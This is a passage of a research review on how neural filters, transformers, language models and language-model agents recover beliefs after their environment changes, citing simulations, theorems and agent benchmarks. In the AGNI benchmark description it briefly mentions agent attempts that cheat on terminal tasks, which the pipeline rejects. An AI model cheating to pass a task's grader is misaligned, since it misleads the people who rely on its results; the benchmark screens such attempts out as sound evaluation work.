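With ℓ = 3 and m = 4, doubling the gain multiplies this number by more than 4,000. It is an upper limit on what the decoder needs, and practical decoders can be far smaller. The bound on the error from sensor noise also grows with κ^ℓ, so the trade-off between speed and noise is steeper than it was for forgetting factors.

Andrieu and colleagues tested the trade-off on a simulated oscillator with an unknown constant, which the network had to infer from the oscillator's position. They trained 144 networks, one for each combination of six gains (0.5 to 20), eight decoder widths (32 to 4,096) and three random seeds. Higher gains made the error fall faster at first, but at every width the long-run error was lowest at a gain of about 2 and rose beyond that. Wider decoders reduced the long-run error. The example also shows that a contracting network can hold a belief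 about a constant, as long as the observations keep revealing it.

In theory, the network can reach any precision in any given time, provided that noise-free observations over an arbitrarily short interval determine the state. Coin flips are noisy and arrive one at a time, so no gain could make a network recover faster than the detection limit of about ten flips. When observations come at intervals, the proof also requires shorter intervals for higher gains.

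A mobile robot estimates its position by adding up wheel and motion-sensor readings, and small errors accumulate into drift. In the robot experiment, the researchers trained networks to correct this drift on real recordings of about 22 km and 13 hours of driving across 12 floors of three buildings, then tested them in a fourth building. They scored each network by the share of positions with an error below a given percentage of the distance travelled. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network, greatly improved the estimates. A version with contraction built in did better still, and its results varied less across five training runs.

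The contracting network met the theorem's condition at all 26,888 time steps from a separate validation floor. Its contraction rate was about 2.2 per second, above the required 1. At that rate, a difference between two hidden states halves in about a third of a second, or one reading interval. The network can therefore use only the last few seconds of data, which is evidently enough for this task.

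The ordinary GRU was also contracting in practice. In 20 trials, the researchers started two copies of it from different hidden states and gave them the same inputs, and the copies converged. They suggest that well-trained sequence models may become contracting on their own. The evidence so far comes from one kind of network on one task that seems to need little memory. Forgetting this quickly would hurt performance on a task that depends on events from ten minutes earlier.

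### A linear update without a cap

A contracting network can also forget its start at the same guaranteed rate as the exact filter and still recover far more slowly. Wen and colleagues show this with a linear version of the coin filter's update:

h ← (1 − 2q) · h + log-likelihood ratio of the new observation

Near even odds, the linear rule gives almost exactly the same result as the exact filter. The linear rule always removes the same small percentage of the log-odds, but the exact filter discounts a confident belief much more heavily, which caps its predicted log-odds.

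In a long stay in state A, the linear rule's average log-odds settle at 0.549/(2q). For q = 0.01 that is 27.5, the confidence of the fixed-coin learner after 50 flips. After a switch, the average falls towards −27.5 and crosses zero when (1 − 2q)^m = ½, so the number of flips is

m ≈ log 2 / (2q) ≈ 0.35 / q

This gives about 34 flips for q = 0.01 and about 350 for q = 0.001. The exact filter's recovery time grows only with log(1/q). The estimate from its cap gave 8 and 13 flips, and running its recursion gave 7 and 11. More informative observations don't help the linear rule, because they raise its confidence before the switch as much as they lower it afterwards.

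Rarer switches don't make the linear rule right more often. As q becomes small, the share of time it spends on the wrong side tends to ½ − 1/π, or about 18%. In Wen and colleagues' simulations, which use Gaussian readings instead of flips, the share was between 18% and 20% for every q from 1/32 to 1/4,096. By contrast, the exact coin filter favours the wrong state for about 7% of flips at q = 0.01 and 1% at q = 0.001. At the smallest q in the simulations, the exact filter gave the true state a probability of at least 15/16 on nearly every step that the linear rule got wrong.

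Wen and colleagues prove that the linear rule loses at least 3/80 of a nat at each step where it is on the wrong side while the exact filter is confidently right. To complete the proof that these errors reduce accuracy by a fixed amount however small q is, they still need to show that the probability of such a step stays above some positive minimum as q goes to zero. The simulations strongly suggest that it does.

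Capping the log-odds removes the problem. Wen and colleagues compared the exact filter with the linear rule and two capped versions of that rule. One version cuts off the log-odds at the exact filter's limit, and the other bends them smoothly towards it with a tanh function. At q = 1/256, after 2,048 steps, the KL divergence from the exact filter's forecast averaged 5.5 nats for the linear rule, 0.001 for the cut-off version and 0.006 for the tanh version. For the coin at q = 0.01, the cut-off rule reverses on the 8th flip, one flip later than the exact filter.

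The slowness comes more from the factor 1 − 2q than from linearity. Bordignon and colleagues' adaptive rule is the same recurrence on a different scale, with a step size δ in place of 2q. With δ = 0.1, the rule reverses as quickly as the exact filter at q = 0.01. A linear network could learn such a factor, but the best value depends on the switching rate and the strength of the evidence, so the value learned in training may no longer be suitable after a shift.

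### Trained networks on short and long sequences

According to a 2023 result by Bishop and Bonilla, cited by Wen and colleagues, recurrent networks can approximate Bayesian filters over any fixed length of time, and indefinitely under extra conditions. Whether training finds such a network has to be tested. Wen and colleagues trained GRUs and Mamba networks of about 20,000 parameters each on a two-state model with Gaussian readings. Mamba is a selective state space model, which updates its hidden state linearly with a decay that depends on the current input. A third type of network received only a short window of recent readings.

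Some networks learned to predict the next observation, and others learned to copy the exact filter's probabilities (distillation). Wen and colleagues scored each network on a scale where 0 is the loss of a selective model whose state is a single number, and 1 is the loss of the tanh rule. The table gives the scores for the networks that learned to predict observations, tested on sequences of the same length as in training.

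| Switch probability q | GRU | Mamba, two blocks | Window of recent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.61 | −1.59 | −2.75 |
| 1/16 | 1.00 | −0.09 | −1.17 |
| 1/32 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 1/64 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| 1/128 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| 1/256 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.87 |

The researchers required in advance that Mamba score at least 0.5 at five of the six values of q, but it did so at only four. They therefore don't claim that trained networks learn to behave like their capped rule. The failures are small in absolute terms, since the full range of scores from 0 to 1 spans only 0.0015 nats at q = 1/8. With distillation, all the networks scored above 0.5 at every q.

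These sequences were four to seven steps long. At q = 1/256, fewer than 3% of them contain a switch, so a network can score well without recovering from one. Wen and colleagues then ran the same networks on sequences of length 8/q, from 64 to 2,048 steps, which contain eight switches on average.

The GRUs mostly stayed accurate on longer sequences, scoring at least 0.5 at four of the six values of q after learning from observations and at all six after distillation. The two-block Mamba reached 0.5 at only two values after learning from observations, and a one-block version at none, with a worst score of −32.65. After distillation, neither Mamba reached 0.5 at any value, although both had done so at all six on short sequences. Matching the exact filter at the training length therefore did not ensure accuracy on longer sequences.

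The difference may arise because a GRU's hidden state is bounded: at each step, the GRU blends its old state with a new candidate whose components lie between −1 and 1. Mamba's decay depends on the current input but not on the hidden state, so a layer can't discount its evidence more heavily just because it has accumulated a lot. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and seven-step training may have given Mamba too few examples of a long stay followed by a switch. Wen and colleagues measured only the average loss at the last step of each sequence, so their results don't show how many steps a trained network needs to recover.

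### When the shift lies outside the training data

In these tests, only the sequence length differed from training. The switch probability and the kind of readings stayed the same, but a real-world shift can change both.

Suppose a linear rule's decay is set for q = 0.001, but the coin begins to switch with probability 0.01 per flip. The rule needs hundreds of flips to build up or reverse a belief, but the coin stays in each state for only 100 flips on average. As a result, the rule favours the wrong state on about 38% of flips. An exact filter with the same outdated q would do so on only about 10%, because its cap keeps the old evidence small enough for new flips to reverse.

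Andrieu and colleagues' contracting network is built to meet their condition for every possible input, and so is Schulze and colleagues' encoder. Both therefore still forget their starting state after a shift, even on data unlike any in training. The ordinary GRU has no such guarantee, and the researchers observed it to contract only on recordings from the robot.

The decoder has no such protection. In Andrieu and colleagues' theory, the function that maps the physical state to the hidden state depends on how the system moves. If a robot's wheels wear down, its hidden state will converge to a different function of its position and speed, but the decoder will still invert the old one. The network then settles quickly on a wrong estimate, much as a filter with wrong transition rules settles at an error floor.

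Testing can't fully make up for this. Zhang and Xu prove that if the collected data don't cover some region of the possible states, no method that uses only those data can certify which differences the network must preserve there without further assumptions. The data can't distinguish between two worlds that differ only in that region. Even with full access, certification takes a lot of data. For a simulated pendulum, Zhang and Xu reset the simulator to 75 chosen combinations of position and speed and collected 337,500 outcomes. In a four-dimensional example, their sufficient sample size is about 10 billion.

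Little work seems to address such shifts directly for networks that act as filters. The closest paper that Wen and colleagues cite is *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks for Unknown Systems* (Tang, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026), which studies how these models generalise. Wen and colleagues instead hold the update rule fixed and measure how much its differences from exact filtering worsen its performance.

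## How quickly do transformers and language models revise beliefs held in context?

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer still has the outdated observations in its context window after a shift, so it recovers only if it gives them less weight.

Balim, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, trained a transformer on output from 20,000 random linear systems and tested it on new ones. After about 20 observations of a new system, it forecast as well as a Kalman filter with the correct model. When they replaced the system with another random one at step 50, the error jumped and took about 50 steps to return to its earlier level. They attribute the slower recovery to the old data in the context. About half the data still came from the old system when the error recovered, so the transformer had apparently learned to give that data less weight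 than the new data.

### A transformer that averages over change points

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, ask whether a transformer can handle such changes as well as an ideal Bayesian learner. Their sequences consist of pairs of an input x and a label y. The label is a weighted sum of the input's components plus noise, and the weights change once, at an unknown point. The ideal forecast is an average over the candidate change points k:

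forecast = sum over k of α(k) · m(k)

Here m(k) is the forecast based only on the pairs after k, and α(k) is the probability that the change happened at k. Adams and MacKay's method averages over run lengths in a similar way but allows any number of changes.

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads collect weighted averages of information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then processes what they collected. Dudley and colleagues show how to set the weights of a few such layers so that they compute the ideal forecast. A coin that gives 38 heads in 50 flips and then 3 heads in 12 is enough to illustrate the steps:

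1. In the first layer, a head gives all earlier flips equal weight, which yields the share of heads so far. The feedforward network multiplies this share by the position to get a running count, which is 38 at flip 50 and 41 at flip 62.
2. In the second layer, one head per candidate change point fetches the count at that point, and the feedforward network subtracts it from the latest count. For a change after flip 50, the result is 3 heads in 12 flips.
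3. The remaining layers turn these counts into a forecast and a likelihood for each candidate, convert the likelihoods into probabilities and average the forecasts.

In the regression problem, the running totals contain the squares of the labels as well as products of inputs and labels. The likelihoods depend on the squares, but the forecasts m(k) don't.

Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer of this kind can get arbitrarily close to the ideal forecast for any bounded inputs. The number of heads it needs grows with the number of candidate change points, but the number of layers stays the same. One head is enough if the change point is known, while eleven are required if the change could come anywhere from the 10th to the 20th pair.

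The proof sketch mistakenly scores each candidate only on the observations after it, on the assumption that the terms for earlier observations cancel. They don't cancel, because each candidate assigns a different set of observations to the old rule. For the coin, this scoring would always favour the latest candidate, since each extra flip multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. The construction still works, because the running count at each candidate is enough to calculate the missing term.

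The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so Dudley and colleagues also trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each sequence had 30 pairs. In training, the change came at a random point between the 10th and the 20th pair, while in the test it always came after the 12th. The researchers averaged the squared error at each step over 5,000 test sequences. Some transformers received the exact change point in advance, some received it just after the change, and others had to infer it.

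| Stage | Change point inferred | Told after the change | Told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | higher error, because the forecast hedges | higher error | lowest error |
| First pair after it | large spike | large spike | about the error of a learner with no data |
| Second pair after it | still high | same as told in advance | falling with new data |
| Later pairs | catches up after several more pairs | same as told in advance | falling with new data |

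The transformer that was given the change point in advance closely matched an oracle, a regression that is also given the change point and uses only pairs generated by the current rule. The transformers that had to infer the change point closely matched the Bayesian average over change points, so their error was close to the lowest any learner can achieve without being told when the change happened.

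Dudley and colleagues report a spike of almost ten times the baseline error. If the old and new weights were independent draws of the same size, as in the theory, a forecast from the old weights would have only about twice the squared error of a forecast made with no data. The exact height of the spike therefore needs some caution.

In another test, the new weights were nearly the old ones with their signs reversed. The transformer given the change point matched a Bayesian learner that uses this relation. The old data remained useful, much as someone who had already estimated a coin's bias would have little left to estimate if they knew the new bias was one minus the old.

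All these transformers were trained on sequences with exactly one change, which fell within a known stretch of the sequence. In terms of the coin example, training gave them the correct switch probability. The training sequences that Balim and colleagues describe had no such change, which may be why their transformer recovered more slowly, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

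If people know when a change happened, they can give the model the date. Dudley and colleagues did this with a pretrained forecasting model and data on infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, a period with several changes in health policy. Including each observation's distance in time from the policy change in the input cut the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage faded as new data came in.

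### Attention with a forgetting factor

Ordinary attention compares each new position with all earlier ones. Linear attention, a cheaper variant, adds each example's contribution to a running sum S and reads its forecasts from that sum. Gated linear attention shrinks the old sum before each addition:

S ← γ · S + contribution of the new example

An example seen j steps ago therefore has weight γ^j, as in the forgetting-factor learner. With γ = 1, this is plain linear attention, which does not discount older examples.

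Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study this mechanism on a regression problem whose weights drift. Each step multiplies the weights by a number a, which is below 1, and adds noise. For a given γ, they prove that an idealised form of gradient descent finds the best values for the rest of the network, and they derive the resulting error. If the inputs have many dimensions, the error is lowest, under further approximations, when γ equals a. This makes sense because, in the long run, the weights from j steps ago have a correlation of a^j with the current ones, so an example that old should have about that much influence. If a is 0.95, an example should lose half its influence in about 14 steps.

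Qin and colleagues call the result a learnable recency bias, but their theorem treats γ as fixed and covers only the learning of the other parameters. In the experiments, they compared the errors for several values of γ. The theory also doesn't cover the original version of gated linear attention, which computes a separate factor from each piece of input and so might let a network discard old data abruptly when something changes.

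They also report lower errors than two classical adaptive filters. One of these, recursive least squares, has its own forgetting factor, which they set to 0.98 throughout, even for a drift with a = 0.8, where the correlation between old and new weights halves in about three steps. A better choice might have removed much of this difference in error. In another experiment, a γ of 0.9 improved a modified GPT-2 at classifying the sentiment of sentences. The meaning of "positive" doesn't change between examples, so this gain probably has little to do with tracking change.

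Because the drift is gradual, the experiments don't measure recovery from a sudden shift.

### Choosing actions when rewards change

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Recovery is harder here than with the coin, because an agent that keeps choosing the same action may not find out that another has become better. The usual measure is dynamic regret, the total reward the agent would have earned by choosing the best action at each step, minus what it earned.

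Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a suitably trained transformer has a dynamic regret of at most about

min{ √(J · T), Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T }

where T is the number of rounds, J is one more than the number of changes and Δ is their total size. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Apart from these, no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

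With one change in 10,000 rounds, the first term is 141. If the action the agent had been choosing becomes worse than the best action by 0.5, an agent with a regret of 141 could keep choosing it for at most about 280 rounds. This figure is rough because the bound omits constants. The theorem limits the total loss rather than the delay after each change, so the agent can recover very slowly from a change that causes little loss.

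The transformer gets this performance by imitating MASTER, an algorithm that Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER runs copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm on stretches of different lengths and restarts when recent rewards no longer fit the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate both operations, so it can in effect ignore old data that remain in its context.

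The proof assumes that the ordinary algorithm works well when rewards hardly change, and that a transformer can imitate it as closely as desired. Earlier work had shown that transformers can imitate two standard algorithms, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, this closely. For T rounds, the amount of training data must also grow with T³ log T, and the imitation error for each decision must be below about 1/T³. For 1,000 rounds, that means about 7 billion recorded runs, times an unknown constant, and layers on the order of ten trillion units wide in the theorem's transformer. No existing model comes near that width, although Chen and colleagues write that modern language models readily meet the requirements on data and model size. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so much smaller transformers may still do well.

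In experiments, their 16-layer transformer matched and sometimes beat LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the MASTER versions of both. In one of the two environments, a cosine wave multiplied all rewards, so the best available action became the worst every half-cycle. Psychologists call this reversal learning. The test cycles lasted about 56 and 40 rounds, and the training cycles lasted between 50 and 200. Because the wave is regular, the transformer may have learned to anticipate reversals instead of detecting them, and we can't tell which from total regret. In the other environment, the changes raised the level of the rewards, apparently without changing which action was best.

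### Forgetting factors fitted to language models

The transformers discussed so far were trained specifically on the kind of problem used to test them. A pretrained language model, by contrast, has learned from ordinary text and is not given the rate at which coins change. Gupta and colleagues tested how such models discount old evidence, using the coin that goes from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. They presented the flips as text, recorded the probability each model assigned to "heads" as the next word, and fitted the forgetting factor γ that best reproduced each model's forecasts.

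The table shows recovery times calculated from their factors with the formulas for the forgetting-factor learner. As before, the times are for the average path. "Instruct" marks models trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Fitted γ | Flips until it favours tails | Flips until within 0.05 | Standing noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
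| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1 | 4 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 2 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 6 | 18 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 6 | 19 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 8 | 25 | 0.09 |

Several models appear to recover faster than the ideal switching filter, which takes 7 flips to change sides and 11 to come within 0.05. But when γ is below 0.5, the latest flip has more weight than all the earlier ones combined, so the model's forecast leans towards tails after every tail, even while the coin still lands heads three times in four. Such a model recovers quickly because it retains little evidence from earlier flips, and for the same reason its forecast never settles near the truth. The three models with γ around 0.9 strike a more useful balance between fast recovery and a stable forecast.

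Gupta and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models generally forget faster. Their evidence is three pairs of models, and in the Mistral pair the instruction-tuned version forgets more slowly. They published the factors without margins of error.

The conversion probably overstates recovery, because a forgetting-factor learner's average forecast eventually reaches the true bias. The language models favoured heads before they had seen any flips. Those without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Examples corrected the forecasts much more than such statements did, but even 100 examples didn't bring Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts fully to the correct value. After a change towards tails, part of this preference for heads may remain as an error that further flips don't remove.

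Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model often ended up further from the correct forecast than smaller ones did. In a related test, a model's total attention to a segment of flips had almost no correlation with how far its forecast was from the Bayesian one, so attention weights are a poor guide to how quickly a model will recover.

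### Updating too little or too much

A model can depart from Bayes' rule by discounting, or by giving each new observation too much or too little influence from the start. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility with seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and after each partial history the researchers measured the probability it assigned to heads on the next flip. The coin's bias was fixed at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

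The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger ones distinguished the three coins more clearly, but their forecasts were frequently near 0 or 1 where a Bayesian learner would have stayed closer to 0.5. Small models also gave visibly different forecasts when all the flips came in a single prompt, so part of their error came from the prompt format.

These results don't show how fast the models would recover from a change. A model that overshoots might be giving too much weight to recent flips, in which case it would also reverse its belief quickly. Or it might become nearly certain after seeing a modest majority of heads, and reverse its belief only when the majority reversed. The prompts include running totals of heads and tails, which would favour the second behaviour. After a change, those totals combine flips from the old coin and the new one.

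Another test in *BayesBench* shows that a model that identifies the hidden state well does not always forecast well, and vice versa. The models were given 50 film ratings from an unknown user and had to classify the user as one of four types and predict the user's rating of another film. The table gives the total variation distance from the Bayesian answer for the smallest and largest model of each family.

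| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Larger models came closer to the right belief about the user but further from the right forecast. The Bayesian reference had more detailed information about the user types than the models did, so some gap between them was unavoidable, but this doesn't explain why the forecasts got worse as model size increased.

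*BayesBench* also tests a case where models start with something close to a wrong belief. Models read about a social conflict in stages and estimated the probability that the person telling the story was at fault. They sided with the storyteller more when a simulated user told the story in conversation than when they read the same facts outside a conversation. This bias was strongest early on. Larger models corrected much of it as more facts came out, while smaller ones tended to keep it.

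### How much evidence an answer is worth

Two models can give the same forecast and still recover at very different speeds. One head in two flips and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next flip should change the first estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore separate a belief's content (its current forecast) from its weight (the number of new observations it is worth).

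They measure weight by giving a model some evidence with a share π of heads, and then m new flips with a share κ. Across many such cases, they fit

new forecast = c + a · π + S · κ

where c is a constant, a is the remaining influence of the old evidence and S is the influence of the new. The weight is m · a/S. For a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior, 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64, as it should be.

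Li and colleagues applied this to nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed 64 flips one by one, and others only stated the number of heads and tails. The prompts asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 flips or the probability of heads on the next flip. An ideal learner would have a weight of 64 in all four combinations. The table shows the weights for five of the larger models.

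| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Counts, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Counts, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

These weights imply recovery times if a model keeps adding up new flips as a learner that assumes a fixed coin would. When the coin changes from 0.75 to 0.25, a belief of weight w crosses 0.5 after w flips and comes within 0.05 of the truth after 9w. With the expected-count question, a summary of the same 64 flips would take about 80 flips to correct in Qwen3.5-397B and almost 1,400 in Qwen3.8-27B. These are extrapolations, because Li and colleagues tested only short runs of new flips, usually 16. But the differences are large and don't shrink with model size.

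The layout of the new evidence matters even more. When 16 new flips came on a separate line with a label that marked them as new, Llama-3.1-8B changed its forecast of the next outcome, and its old record of 64 flips had a weight of 17. When the same 16 flips continued the old line, its forecast didn't respond to them, and Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B responded only slightly. This second format matches the example used throughout these calculations, a coin that changes in the middle of a long list, and the models barely began to recover within 16 flips.

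This is hard to reconcile with the forgetting factor of 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which seems to be the model Li and colleagues tested. With that factor, the old flips would have almost no influence after 16 new ones. The two experiments used differently worded prompts, and Gupta and colleagues wrote out the flips as a sentence. A forgetting factor fitted with one prompt may therefore not apply to the same model with another.

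Li and colleagues suggest that the models re-estimate an answer from the text each time rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind it. In one experiment that supports this, they used steering, which changes a model's internal activations directly, to add a vector that gave the model the forecast it would have had after a different record of flips. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new flips removed most of the added change, while a neutral passage of similar length left it in place. Natural beliefs of the same kind kept over 40% of their content after 16 flips. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the added belief lasted about as long as a natural one. This might be because three quarters of that model's layers carry a recurrent state in place of ordinary attention over earlier text, but the study tested only one model of this type.

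Written reasoning largely removed the effect of format. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 flips then had a weight of 58 to 67, whether they came as a list or as counts. That is nearly ideal if the coin never changes, but if it has changed, adding up all the flips makes recovery as slow as the fixed-coin learner's, taking about 64 flips to get back to 0.5 and 576 to come within 0.05. Reasoning would speed up recovery only if the model also considered that the coin might have changed, which these experiments didn't test.

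The most recent commercial models have been tested only briefly. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the full list each a weight near 64. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers, so its result may also come from written counts. None of these three models, nor the open models in the coin experiments, was tested on a reversal task. The results for pretrained models therefore cover only forecasts, mostly by open models, and don't show how soon a model would change its choices.

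## Do language-model agents notice that their environment has changed?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools or typing commands and sees only the results of its own actions. A wrong belief can therefore keep it from seeing the evidence that would correct it, as in the bandit problems of the previous section.

Suppose an agent chooses one of two options in each round. Option 1 pays out with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25, so the agent, having learned this, has settled on option 1. Option 2 then improves to 0.75. The agent now forgoes an average of 0.25 payouts per round and never finds out, because option 1 pays as before. The KL divergence in the detection limit is therefore zero, so no method could detect the change. If option 1 had got worse instead, every round would have given the agent evidence of the change.

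An agent that expects such changes can still miss them. Suppose it knows that option 2's payout rate switches between 0.25 and 0.75 with probability 0.01 per round. Without new observations, its forecast for option 2 rises from 0.25 towards 0.5 but never above it, so an agent that always takes the option with the higher forecast never goes back. If option 1's payout rate were 0.45, the agent would go back after about 80 rounds. The agent does better if it tries option 2 every tenth round, regardless of its forecasts. With average results, its belief then reverses on the third try after the change, which comes within 30 rounds. While option 2 is still worse, these tries lower the expected number of payouts by 0.025 per round.

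An agent can fail to recover because it never sees evidence of the change, sees the evidence but doesn't update its belief, or updates its belief but doesn't change its actions. More exploration helps only in the first case.

### Evidence that the agent never collects

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) lets agents decide what to observe. Each episode presents cases from a field such as finance or manufacturing. Each case is described by several numbers, and the agent must pick one of four actions for it. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent may query the rule with cases of its own. Partway through the episode, the rule changes without notice, replacing one of its inputs with another and reversing the effect of a third.

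Eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were scored on a scale where random choices earn 0 and perfect choices earn 100. Six had clearly learned something before the change. Their scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch afterward and were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels in the last two batches.

The agents also had to report, once before the change and once at the end, which inputs mattered and in which direction. The two reports were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. After the change, GPT-6 Luna repeated on average fewer than one of its earlier queries per episode. Repeating a query is the most direct test, because a different result for the same case shows that the rule has changed. The stronger models identified the change better in episodes where they repeated more queries.

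Forcing agents to query more raised the average number of distinct queries from 34 to 54 per episode, but scores fell by 2 points. The agents may have chosen uninformative cases, although the study did not measure this directly.

GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are the newest models in these tests, and both fell well short of a full recovery. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 out of 100 for identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored 48. GPT-6 Sol did worse after the rule change, yet its overall score hardly rose when the researchers removed the change, and these two results are hard to reconcile. No comparable results seem to exist yet for Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

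A model can also miss the evidence during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle for which they could calculate the right moment to switch tools. A key normally opens a chest four times in five. In 5% of chests the lock has changed, so the key never works but a hammer does. The key is five times as likely to fail if the lock has changed, so an ideal agent's belief in a change rises from 5% to 21%, 57% and 87% after one, two and three failures. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once that belief passes about 44%, which takes two failures.

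The models learned from games by a player who switched with exactly these probabilities, and they copied the player closely. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that led to success, then made them more decisive. Their probability of switching after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, and their probability of switching after two rose from 56% to 77%.

In other versions, the original games rarely showed the switch. When it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Reinforcement learning can't reward an action the model doesn't try, and training kept rewarding the key, so the switch became even rarer. With four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs learned to use it. These models had at most 85 million parameters, so the experiment shows how this failure can happen, but not how often it affects commercial agents.

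### When agents run into the change

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a test in which agents can hardly avoid the change. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts from tasks that an agent solves by typing commands in a computer terminal:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
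2. GPT-5.5 lists what the attempts took for granted, for example that the agent can write to a certain folder.
3. The pipeline changes the environment so that one of these assumptions fails, perhaps by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the automatic grader stay the same.
4. The pipeline keeps the changed task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once by adapting to the change. It rejects the task if any attempt cheats.

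Seven models made five attempts at each of 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. Average success fell from 84% on the original tasks to 53% on the changed ones in the largest of three task sets, and from 64% to 38% and 56% to 40% in the other two. The table gives the results for the largest set, and its last column gives the share of attempts at changed tasks in which the agent repeated an approach that had already failed.

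| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Attempts that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 93% | 75% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 74% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 29% | 28% |
| Grok-4.20 | 72% | 36% | 41% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65% | 24% | 28% |

Success on the original tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent adapts when they change. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points worse on the changed ones.

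Agents used the changed part of the environment in at least 91% of attempts, so they rarely failed because they hadn't encountered it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was wrong in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then found a working new approach in 78% of all attempts, compared with 47% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 noticed a problem but didn't overcome it in at least a third of its attempts, compared with at least 3% for GPT-5.5. In some of these attempts, the agent may have tried a new approach that failed, because the researchers counted a new approach only if it overcame the obstacle.

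Success rates don't measure how long recovery took, unlike metrics such as mean time to recovery. The closest figure here is the number of extra turns the models took on changed tasks. The three models that adapted best averaged 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns, while the three weakest averaged less than one. The weaker models often stopped too soon, and Mistral-Large-3 ended 31% of its attempts right after a failed or incomplete step.

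All of these results come from one agent program with a limit of 32 turns. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks, decided which were solvable and judged the stages of each attempt, so comparisons between it and the other models need some caution.

### Evidence that the agent sees but doesn't believe

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete task solutions in the agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, the documentation described a command that returned the complete solution. Agents saw this description in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

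These figures probably overstate the problem. An agent may leave a ready-made solution alone because using it looks like cheating, and nothing in these environments changed during the task. The three models also date from 2025. More reasoning did help one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, which used the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high. Such gains may come from more exhaustive search rather than better deduction, as they did in *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on tools whose behaviour changes. Higher reasoning settings raised completion rates there, but at a much higher cost.

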